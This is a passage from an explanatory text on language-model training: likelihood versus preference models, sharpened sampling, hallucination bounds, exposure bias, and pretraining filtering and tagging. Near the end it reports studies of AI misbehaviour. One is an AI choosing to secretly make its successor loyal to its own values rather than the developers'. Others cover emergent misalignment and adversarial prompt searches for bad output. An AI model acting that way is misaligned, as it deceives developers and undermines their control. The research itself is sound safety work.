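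The numbers from Holtzman and colleagues support this reply. With plain sampling, GPT-2 fell into loops in 0.22 percent of passages, compared with 0.28 percent of passages written by people. The loops that filled the greedy text were therefore rare in the model's distribution. Even the feedback effect could be accurate prediction, since someone who has written the same sentence fifty times will probably write it again.

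Sampling did reveal a fault of imitation. The sampled text had a perplexity of 22.73, against 12.38 for human text, so the model was drifting into words and contexts that people rarely produce. This fits Zucchet and Linderman's finding that pretrained models leak probability onto text outside their data. Training that matched the examples better would reduce the leak, but ranking texts by probability still wouldn't rank them by merit, because even a perfect model of the coin gives all heads the highest probability.

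The reply successfully defends the training objective, but it includes the concession that the model's probabilities were never meant to rank outputs. Testing whether they can still rank texts that someone has already written requires a different experiment.

### Imitation and preference models as judges

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports the most direct comparison. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared the imitation models described earlier, which were trained only on the better text of each pair, with preference models trained on both texts. The preference loss pushes the better text's score above the worse one's. The researchers then tested how well each model picked out the better text in new pairs. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion weights.

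The researchers used the imitation model to rank texts by average log-probability per token, because the total log-probability favours short texts too strongly. For example, if a five-token answer has a probability of 0.3 at each token and a twenty-token answer has 0.5, the totals are −6.0 and −13.9, so the short answer ranks first even though each of its tokens is less likely. The averages are −1.20 and −0.69, which put the longer answer first. Averaging significantly improved the imitation model's results when the responses differed in length, so using it made the comparison fairer to likelihood.

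The researchers divided nine datasets by whether the underlying judgment was pass or fail, or a matter of degree.

| Dataset | What the model has to recognise | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Code Correctness | A Python function that passes its tests | Pass/fail |
| Lambada | The right completion of a passage | Pass/fail |
| Commonsense Morality | Whether an action is acceptable | Pass/fail |
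| Deontology | Whether a claim about duties is reasonable | Pass/fail |
| Justice | Whether a claim about fairness is reasonable | Pass/fail |
| Virtue | Whether a character shows a given trait | Pass/fail |
| Learn to Summarize | The summary that people preferred | Graded |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of an event | Graded |
| Utilitarianism | The more pleasant of two scenarios | Graded |

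The two methods performed almost equally well on the six pass/fail datasets. The preference model did much better on the three graded datasets, and on average its lead grew with model size.

Imitation and preference modelling also performed similarly on code. The team collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests from public repositories, discarded the original code, and had models write eight new versions of each function. The team then ran the tests and made training pairs from the correct and incorrect versions. For each function in the test set, models wrote 100 versions, and the team measured how often each method's top pick from a given number of candidates was correct. For some models, choosing among more candidates made the preference model's top pick worse, so a learned ranking can also be unreliable at its extremes.

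The near tie between likelihood and learned judges came from tasks with a right answer that the model already predicted well, an advantage likelihood would not have everywhere. The code models were trained on a great deal of Python before fine-tuning, and Lambada is very close to the next-token prediction of pretraining. The paper mentions that other researchers found a clearer benefit from learned judges on mathematics problems, using thousands of times less training data, and suggests that its own stronger imitation baseline may explain the difference.

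For summaries, the team used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, with 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing. No summary in this set is simply correct, but one summary in a pair is usually better than the other.

The researchers explain the gap by saying that imitation has no good way to use graded data. An imitation model can train on only the best texts, which leaves few examples, or on many texts of lower quality, which it then learns to imitate. Suppose five summaries have grades from 1 to 5, and people compare each pair of neighboring grades. The imitation model trains on the better summary in each pair, so it trains on grades 2 through 5 alike and never learns that grade 2 lost to grade 3. A preference model trains on all four comparisons and can recover the full ranking. Code that passes or fails its tests doesn't pose this problem, because a correct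 function is always the better text in a pair with an incorrect one.

Model-written text may also explain part of the gap. In a different experiment, the team notes that both the summaries and HellaSwag contain such text. A preference model could gain accuracy by learning to spot it, while a likelihood ranking may favour it because a model assigned it high probability. The team guarded against this in Code Correctness by comparing only model-written functions, but did not do the same for the other two sets. However, people wrote the scenarios in Utilitarianism, and the preference model was clearly ahead there too. The paper also acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds of task is somewhat loose. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but its quality seems to be a matter of degree.

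Even with these reservations, the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of comparing better text with worse. Both methods started from the same models and the same pairs, and imitation lacked only this comparison. The comparison made a large difference on graded tasks.

### Likelihood and reward after alignment

Developers now usually train models further on human preferences, which could change how likelihood relates to quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a version of it tuned by RLHF, and the reward model used in the tuning. The tuned model answered 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 decoding settings. For each of the 50,000 answers, the researchers computed the log-probability under the original model and the reward model's score.

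Across single answers, probability and reward had a rank correlation of 0.38. If both followed bell curves, the more probable of two answers would have the higher reward about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But when Tan and colleagues compared the averages of large collections of answers, the correlation was −0.93. Collections generated at a higher temperature, a decoding setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, had lower average probability and higher average reward.

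These results can both be true, and a short derivation shows why. In the idealised case, RLHF turns the original distribution p into a new one, q, that multiplies each text's probability by a factor depending on its reward r:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

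Over a large collection of samples from q, the average of the left-hand side approaches a constant, the negative entropy of q. The averages of log p and r/β must then sum to a constant too, so a collection with a higher average for one has a lower average for the other. Within each collection, the more probable answers can still be the better ones. Statisticians call this reversal between individuals and groups Simpson's paradox.

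The −0.93 is therefore mostly a result of how RLHF combines the two quantities, and it does not mean that the more probable of two answers tends to be worse. The relevant figure for ranking is 0.38, but it is a rough guide because it pools answers to a thousand different prompts and uses a reward model's score as the measure of quality. That score is only an estimate of what people prefer.

### Sharpened sampling

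If probability is a fair guide for some tasks, a developer might lean on it without going all the way to the maximum. Sharpened sampling does this by raising the probability of every complete text to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(z)^α

When α = 1, this is plain sampling. As α grows, it approaches a search for the most probable text. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among distributions with the same level of diversity, the sharpened distribution is closest to the original in reverse KL divergence.

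Sharpening complete texts differs from the usual temperature setting, which sharpens each token separately. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two openings, A and B, are equally probable. A leads to one complete text with probability 0.4 and another with 0.1, and B leads to two texts with 0.25 each. Token-by-token sharpening leaves A and B at one half each. Sharpening complete texts with α = 2 squares the probability of each text. The squares add up to 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17 for A and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for B, so A rises to 58 percent. The method favours openings that lead to a single very probable ending.

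Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, but a program can generate candidates from the model and accept the more probable ones more often. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 on open-ended continuations. To avoid the likelihood trap, they rejected every candidate above the probability at which their ratings began to fall. They then compared the rest with the output of ordinary decoding methods, using more than 38,000 ratings. Sharpened sampling still performed poorly. When quality mattered more than diversity, nucleus sampling was the best method they tested.

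Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much better results with newer base models. Their procedure repeatedly regenerates part of a draft and keeps or rejects the change according to its likelihood. They report that, without any further training, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and sometimes surpassed it. These problems have checkable answers, like the pass/fail tasks on which likelihood performed about as well as a preference model. A base model can evidently have considerably more ability than plain sampling shows.

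Sharpening amplifies the model's existing ranking, including its mistakes. If a right answer has one wording at 60 percent and a wrong answer has one wording at 40 percent, sharpening with α = 4 raises the right answer's probability to 84 percent. But if the right answer's 60 percent is split evenly among ten wordings, the same setting cuts its total probability to about 0.5 percent.

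## Missing knowledge and accumulating errors

Even if every example in its training text is excellent, a model can write false or incoherent text because it lacks facts that the writers had, or because its own small mistakes lead it into situations that no writer's text contains. These faults have little to do with a missing ranking criterion and call for different repairs, though people often cite both as evidence that imitation has no standard of quality.

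### Imitating a better-informed writer

Suppose an online shop trains a model on the replies of its best support agents. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent checks the order page and answers truthfully. In half of these conversations the parcel is on the van, in 30 percent it is still in the depot, and in 20 percent it is lost. The training text contains the customer's question and the agent's reply, but not the order page.

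The model cannot see the order, so it reaches its lowest loss by giving the three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In general, if h stands for the hidden facts and x for the text,

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

Sampling from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing facts h at random from P(h) and then writing what an agent who had seen them would write. The model in effect makes up an order page and answers as confidently as an agent who had read a real one. Its reply is true only if the made-up status matches the real one, which happens with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. So 62 percent of its replies are false, although every reply in the training text was true. It also never replies that it can't see the order, because the agents who wrote the training text always could.

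This argument comes from discussions among AI alignment researchers, and it applies to asking questions as well as answering them. If the agents need to ask for more information in 5 percent of conversations, an accurate imitator also asks in 5 percent, even if it would need to ask in 60. A model that knew more than the agents would instead ask for information it didn't need. Differences in skill have the same effect as differences in information. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that imitates this person would use one just as seldom, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

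The shop could fix the parcel replies by adding the order page to every prompt, without ranking any replies. But people know a lot that nobody thinks to write down, and when something is missing from the prompt, the model guesses and gives no warning.

The wording of each reply is overconfident, but the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often each outcome occurs. The model gives "on the van" a probability of 0.5, and the parcel is on the van half of the time.

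### Demonstrating answers the model does not know

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, makes a related argument about fine-tuning, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose a demonstration asks where a minor painter was born and gives the correct town. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, fine-tuning strengthens the link between the question and that knowledge. If it didn't, the model may memorise the question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may learn to name a plausible town whenever someone asks for a birthplace, which fits the example equally well. Developers want the model to apply what it learns in fine-tuning to new questions, but here that would mean making up answers.

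Developers don't know which questions a model can't answer, so they can't just leave those questions out of the training data or easily demonstrate "I don't know" in the right places. They can teach a model never to answer questions about people, for example, but that is a poor substitute for declining only when it lacks the answer.

The argument applies only to questions that a model has to answer from memory. It does not apply to summarizing a supplied article, because the model can draw on the text, or to writing a story, which need not be true. Goldberg also concludes that a small model trained to copy a stronger model's answers would learn to invent information when it lacks facts that the stronger model knew, and might learn to decline questions that it could have answered.

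Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but he doesn't give a proof, and readers raised good objections under his essay. One pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, the supervised model made up facts less often than both the base model and the models trained with human feedback. Another replied that the figure pools several model sizes, and that the supervised model beat the feedback-trained one on this measure only at the largest size. A third argued that fine-tuning all the weights can store the new fact, just as pretraining does, so the answer the model learns to give need not be false.

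A model can store one painter's birthplace and also learn the habit of inventing answers, and the balance between the two may shift during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of false answers and later raised it. That fits a milder version of Schulman's argument, that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up but don't always do so.

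### A lower bound on a base model's errors

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a base model will produce them even if its training text contains no errors.

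The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text comes entirely from V. It then considers a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items in the test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items that the model gets wrong on the test, and err is the probability that it writes an error when it generates text, then

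err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the source.

Twice the test error equals the share of the source's text below the threshold plus the share of E above it.

- Every error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model writes errors of this kind at least as often as their share of E.
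- The share of the source's text below the threshold differs by at most δ from the share of the model's own output below it. That output consists of errors and valid texts, and the valid texts together have a probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has at most 1/|E|.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose people ask a model for birthdays. It always gives the correct date for 80 percent of them, and for the rest it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. In the test, it makes no mistakes on the first group. For each of the other birthdays, the true date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model wrongly classifies it as invalid. These dates make up 20 percent of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1, and δ is 0. The bound on the model's error rate is therefore at least 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7 percent, and its actual error rate is 19.9 percent.

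A more cautious model could answer "I don't know" to the 20 percent and make no errors. The bound allows this because the source never contains that answer, so δ rises to 0.2. But imitation training favours the guessing model. The cautious model gives the true dates zero probability, so its loss is infinite, while the guessing model's loss is only log 365, or 5.90, on each unknown date.

Kalai and colleagues give a general reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. The size of δ equals the size of the loss's slope with respect to this factor at 1, so if δ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss. Training a flexible network for long enough should already have made this adjustment.

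Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so how many of them a model lacks depends on how many never appear in its training text. A method due to Alan Turing estimates that number from how many appear exactly once. If many of the birthdays in a collection occur only once, many more probably just missed being included. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) tied the rate of hallucination to the share of facts that appear exactly once, and concluded that the cause has nothing to do with network design or data quality. If 20 percent of birthday facts occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

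The "about" covers a correction for chance. In the 2025 version of the theorem, this correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. It is 0.12 with a million examples, which is more than half of the 20 percent, and 0.015 with a hundred million.

### How far the bound reaches

Although real training text contains errors, the assumption of error-free text makes the result more relevant here, because it shows that perfect examples don't prevent hallucination. The other assumptions are more restrictive.

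The bound is informative only when errors greatly outnumber valid answers. A yes-or-no question has one of each, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side can't exceed zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. A request for an explanation has vast numbers of both good and bad answers, and nobody knows the ratio.

The Is-It-Valid test also picks its errors uniformly, so it gives very little weight to any particular mistake. Sydney would be one of thousands of cities wrongly given as Australia's capital. A model could do nearly perfectly on the test and still repeat this popular misconception, so the bound concerns missing facts and does not affect the argument about frequent falsehoods.

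The theorem by Kalai and colleagues also assumes that the prompt and the response together determine whether an answer is valid. The parcel replies violate this assumption, because "it's on the van" can be true for one customer and false for another who asks in the same words. Kalai and colleagues list such hidden context among the limitations of their framework. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the case of the better-informed writer, which needs the separate argument above.

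Finally, δ is small only for models that still follow the imitation loss. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. This is compatible with the theorem, because GPT-5 had extensive training after pretraining.

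Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one. Kalai and colleagues think the two models had similar training data, so the error came from how V3 processes a word rather than from its training data.

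A rule that ranks true dates above false ones doesn't supply a birthday the model never learned. It could favour "I don't know" over a guess, but many common scoring rules do the reverse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

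"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and declining to answer earns 0. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a model that is 80 percent sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 · 9 = −1 if it answers. Answering raises the expected score above 0 only when the model is more than 90 percent sure. A well-chosen criterion can therefore limit the errors caused by missing knowledge, even though the missing knowledge and the missing criterion are separate faults.

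### Drift

Under teacher forcing, a model trains only on real text, so its own mistakes become part of its context only when it is in use. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The worry is that one odd word creates a context unlike anything in the model's training, the model then makes more mistakes, and the text drifts further from what any writer would have produced.

Suppose the model has a 0.001 probability of making an error at each token. The chance that 1,000 tokens contain no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This calculation shows that a small risk adds up, but it doesn't prove that long texts must fail, as people sometimes claim. If the model recovers immediately after each error, the text will contain one error on average. Drift occurs when an error makes later errors more likely. In the worst case, every token after the first error is also wrong.

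| Length in tokens | Chance of no error | Expected errors with immediate recovery | Expected wrong tokens with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 82% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.0 | 368 |

Going from 100 to 200 tokens doubles the expected number of errors when the model recovers from its mistakes, but nearly quadruples it when the model doesn't. A longer text gives the model more chances to make a first mistake, and more text after that mistake can go wrong. Without recovery, the expected number of errors is roughly εH²/2 for a small error rate ε and a length H. Foster and colleagues recount that Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors in behaviour cloning can grow this fast, using a decision problem with only three situations.

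The standard remedy, from 2011, is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts on its own, and an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached. These corrections are added to the training data, and the procedure repeats. For a self-driving car, the data would then include situations in which the car has drifted towards the edge of the road, which recordings of a good driver seldom contain.

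How much DAgger helps depends on recoverability, written μ, which is the most damage a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound on the total damage is proportional to μH. The bound grows linearly with the length H if μ stays fixed, but it is quadratic again if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, because μ is then as large as H.

DAgger shows that drift is a different fault from the lack of a ranking criterion, because it reduces drift by collecting more demonstrations where the learner needs them, and the expert never compares or scores actions. For text, a person would have to supply the next word at many points in the model's own drafts. This is very laborious, but a stronger model can take the person's place, as in on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, so some of its benefit might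 come from reducing drift rather than from the reward's ranking.

### Why the logarithmic loss does better

The quadratic bound comes from counting mistakes one step at a time and assuming they spread in the worst possible way. Foster and colleagues obtained a much better bound for the logarithmic loss that language models use. Minimising this loss maximises the likelihood of whole texts, so it fits the model to their distribution and not just to single steps.

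Take an expert who always responds to the same situation in the same way. Let n be the number of example texts, |Π| the number of candidate models that training chooses from, and R the highest possible score for a complete text. With probability at least 1 − η, the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/η) / n

The bound doesn't depend directly on the length H. If a reader gives the whole text a single score, the bound is the same for long and short texts. If each token can add a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with length.

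The key step in the proof is to show that the chance of the learner and expert disagreeing anywhere in a text is the same whether one follows the learner's text or the expert's. This is true because the two texts are identical up to the first disagreement. Training measures disagreement on the expert's texts, so the result also holds for the learner's own texts, with no extra penalty for length.

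This is consistent with the figure of 37 percent, because that calculation kept the error rate at 0.001 however long the text was. For a given number of example texts, Foster and colleagues' result limits the chance of any departure in the whole text, so the permitted error rate per token falls as the texts get longer. The rate can fall because a longer example contains more tokens to learn from, and a language model uses the same weights at every position.

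The guarantee is weaker for experts who, like human writers, don't always continue a text in the same way. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. It still doesn't depend on length if the whole text gets a single score, but if every token earns points, the number of examples required can grow with the square of the length. DAgger can't improve on these results in general, as long as the candidate models include the expert and share their weights across positions.

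The first condition is the doubtful one, because no network can exactly reproduce the source of all human text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, shows what can happen when the condition fails. The paper measures the mismatch between model and source by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for a perfect match. Even if some candidate model has a mismatch of only ε², next-token training may choose one whose mismatch is on the order of ε²H. For ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000 tokens, that would be about 0.1, ignoring a constant factor.

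No objective that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid this growth in error in the worst case. Another method could avoid it in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the token-by-token objectives, even for a simple class of models. A model can therefore drift even when it learns from unlimited, flawless examples. These worst-case results don't show how much an actual language model drifts.

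The experimental results are mixed. Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated walking figure and of a program that plays an Atari game, and found that performance relative to the expert didn't get worse as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In their one test with language models, a small GPT-2 had to close sequences of three kinds of brackets in the right order, and it fell further behind the expert as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and support this with a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the expert's weights. The explanation is plausible, but ordinary writing also gets more complicated as it gets longer, so the bracket task may be a better guide to writing than the other two tasks.

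Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found another source of drift in the training procedure. They trained a network to imitate an expert controlling a simulated walker over 1,000 steps, with plentiful data and the same kind of network as the expert's. The imitation loss fell smoothly, but the distance the walker could cover without trouble, and so its reward, swung wildly from one update of the weights to the next. Unlimited fresh data didn't eliminate these swings, but averaging the weights over recent updates largely did. Random variation between batches of examples hardly affected single predictions, but it had large effects once the walker's own actions determined the situations it faced next. Their tests on language were only preliminary, and the effect may be weaker there because a clumsy word need not ruin a text the way a stumble can make a walker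 fall.

### Recovery in text models

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tests how far text models recover from errors. A 16-layer network trained on Wikipedia continued openings made of real text, its own writing, real text with the words shuffled, or random words. If errors build up, the model should do much better after real text than after its own.

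Tianxing He and colleagues saw no difference in quality between a model's continuations of real text and of its own text. After shuffled words, the model still wrote fairly good passages, and even after random words its output had basic grammatical structure. They then scored the continuations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human writing, and divided the score after real text by the score after the model's own text. With openings of 20 to 60 words, this ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 and showed no upward trend. The corresponding ratio for shuffled openings rose from 1.06 to 1.10, so the measure could detect damage. Across all their tests, including human ratings, they found a small loss from the mismatch but no sign that it grew along the text.

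However, the scores mostly reflect fluency. One opening was about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. Continuing its own text, the model wrote that he flew large numbers of Japanese Zero fighters as an instructor at "Moth City". The passage reads smoothly, and BLEU cannot penalise the invention. A model can return to normal-sounding prose after a mistake and still build on a false statement it made earlier. The network was also small by current standards, and the openings were short compared with the thousands of words that models now write.

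Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They report that exposure bias makes errors accumulate, that this leads to poor text, and that perplexity does not capture this accumulation. Perplexity on human-written text can't measure how a model copes with its own mistakes, because the model never has to continue from them during the test.

Different decoding methods may explain part of the disagreement. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 fell into repetitive loops with greedy decoding, but this seldom happened with the plain sampling that He and colleagues used. The same network can therefore recover well under one decoding method and hardly at all under another.

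## How the choice of pretraining text shapes a model

Even if the loss contains no standard of quality, developers can supply one by removing pretraining text, changing the proportions of different kinds of text, or labeling it. The model imitates the text it is trained on, so these choices affect its probabilities.

### A hundred texts about Australia

The earlier collection of 100 texts about Australia's capital illustrates what each method does. In that collection, 39 of the 40 atlas texts and 21 of the 60 casual posts name Canberra. The table gives the probability that a perfect imitator would learn to assign to Canberra.

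| What the developer does | Texts that name Canberra | Probability of Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the collection alone | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Removes the posts | 39 of 40 | 0.975 |
| Includes each atlas text three times | 138 of 180 | 0.77 |
| Labels each text "atlas" or "post" | 60 of 100 | 0.975 after "atlas", 0.35 after "post" |

A developer who distrusted atlases could remove those instead, and training would settle on 0.35 just as readily.

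Removing and repeating texts both amount to giving each text x a weight w(x). If q(x) is the text's share of the collection, the model learns

p(x) = w(x) · q(x) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Removal uses only the weights 0 and 1. The weights do the job of a ranking criterion, because if people write two answers equally often, the model gives more probability to the one with the larger weight.

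Labelling keeps every text. Suppose a program gives each text a score s(x), and the developer puts the word "good" in front of every text that scores at least t. For those texts, the model learns

p(x | good) = q(x) / Σ q(z), summed over all texts z with s(z) ≥ t

and it learns a probability of zero for the rest. This is exactly the distribution that filtering at t would have produced. A perfect imitator prompted with "good" therefore writes the same text as one that never saw the low-scoring documents. Any practical difference between filtering and labelling has to come from what an imperfect network picks up from the text that a filter would have thrown away. If ten of the posts describe daily life in Canberra, which no atlas does, the filtered model learns nothing about it. The labelled model has read those posts and may be able to use them even when it writes like an atlas.

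### Five ways to use a score

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch, each with 124 million weights and on 3.32 billion tokens of text, a small scale even then. For each of their three aims, a program scored every sentence or line of the training text.

- To avoid offensive text, they used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. The score was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic.
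- To avoid leaking personal information, they used a program that finds names, email addresses, phone numbers and the like. The score was minus the number of finds per character.
- To write tidy Python code, they used a checker for PEP8, the language's style guide. The score was minus the number of violations per character.

They then compared plain likelihood with five objectives that use the scores.

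| Objective | What it does with the text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents whose average score is below a threshold |
| Conditional training (tagging) | Puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line and imitates everything |
| Unlikelihood | Imitates high-scoring sentences and lowers the probability of each token in the others |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each sentence's log-likelihood by exp(score/β) |
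| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same with the amount by which the score exceeds the model's own estimate of it |

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same program. The tagged models received the "good" tag first. On the toxicity task, the average score (now the probability of toxicity) was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with tagging. Filtering came first or second among the five on every task. The two weighted objectives barely helped, perhaps partly because the weights were too mild. On the toxicity task, β was 1 for reward-weighted regression, so even a sentence that was certain to be toxic kept 37 percent of the weight of a clean one.

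Filtering did more harm to general ability, which the researchers measured mainly by the forward KL divergence from GPT-3, a far larger model, to their own. On personal information and code style, filtering raised this divergence more than any other objective did. Tagging gave the best combination of low scores and low divergence on toxicity, and on the other two tasks no objective beat it on both measures. The researchers' explanation is similar to the one suggested in the Canberra posts. The tagged network still learns from all of the text because it has to predict all of it, while the tag keeps what it has learned about bad text out of its output. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes tagging as imitating internet text conditioned on its score.

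The filtered models were also trained on less varied text. They trained on as many tokens as the others, but the filter kept only about the best-scoring quarter of the documents, so training covered those documents roughly four times. The filter removed whole documents, while the tags applied to sentences, so removing a document full of insults also removed its harmless sentences. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of keeping bad text.

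The advantage looks smaller on other measures of ability. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tests, the models from the toxicity task averaged 72.1 with plain likelihood, 71.4 with tagging and 71.0 with filtering, and the difference between the last two is within the variation between runs. On programming problems, filtering did better than tagging. The researchers also acknowledge that divergence from GPT-3 is a biased measure, because it favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, even when a model is meant to write differently.

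Introducing the tags late worked less well. The score on personal information was 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. The researchers also used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad output. The model trained with tags from the start took ten rounds of searching to reach the score that a late-tagged model had after one. But every model's score kept getting worse as the search went on, so none was safe against a determined adversary.

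These results only partly answer the doubt that *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* raises about prompting for five-star text, because a simple program can detect an insult or a phone number but not whether a tune is good.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Adding text to the pretraining data can have a large effect even when it is a tiny share of the total. People have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive or attack their makers, and a model prompted to act as an AI may predict that the AI will do the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks with 6.9 billion weights. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or better documents.

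They trained four versions, the first on the ordinary text. For the second, they used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the documents, and replaced those documents with others from the collection. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the tokens, in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. Language models generated these documents as news articles, research papers, film plots and other kinds of text.

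The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can build it to follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. They asked every question in eight formats, with the two actions in both orders. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that goes against the developers' intentions. The last column gives the rate on the covered questions after the models had also been through fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

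| What the model read about AI | Covered questions | Held-out questions | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. It also worked on the held-out questions, so the model had not just memorised answers. The loss was the same in all four cases.

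The 45 percent for the model trained on ordinary text may reflect position bias as much as a preference for bad actions. That model had the strongest bias towards one position, and a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 percent, because each action comes first half of the time. The 9 percent is better evidence of a preference, since a model can only score that low if it tells the two actions apart and consistently picks one.

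The effect also persisted after further fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. However, all four versions were susceptible to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful text, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Later training can also achieve much the same result by itself. Given the same prompt, a finished OLMo 2 model of similar size, which Tice and colleagues had not modified, chose the misaligned action in 8 percent of cases.

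The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell from 49 to 45 percent when the good documents were present throughout, and to 47 percent when they came only near the end. Each version cost roughly $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained only one of each, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to chance.

A more serious limit is that the documents closely resembled the test questions. The researchers also tried adding stories with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well. They suggest that the documents' similarity to the questions may be the main reason. The documents also had little effect on a general personality test. So the experiment shows that a model can learn what an AI should do in situations like those tested, but it is weaker evidence that the model acquires a good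 character.

### Early or late

Tice and colleagues found that adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of training gave most of the benefit. The resulting base model chose the misaligned action in 0.9 percent of cases. After later training, without the special prompt, the rate was 15 percent, compared with 13 percent when the documents were spread throughout and 35 percent with ordinary text. A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing model.

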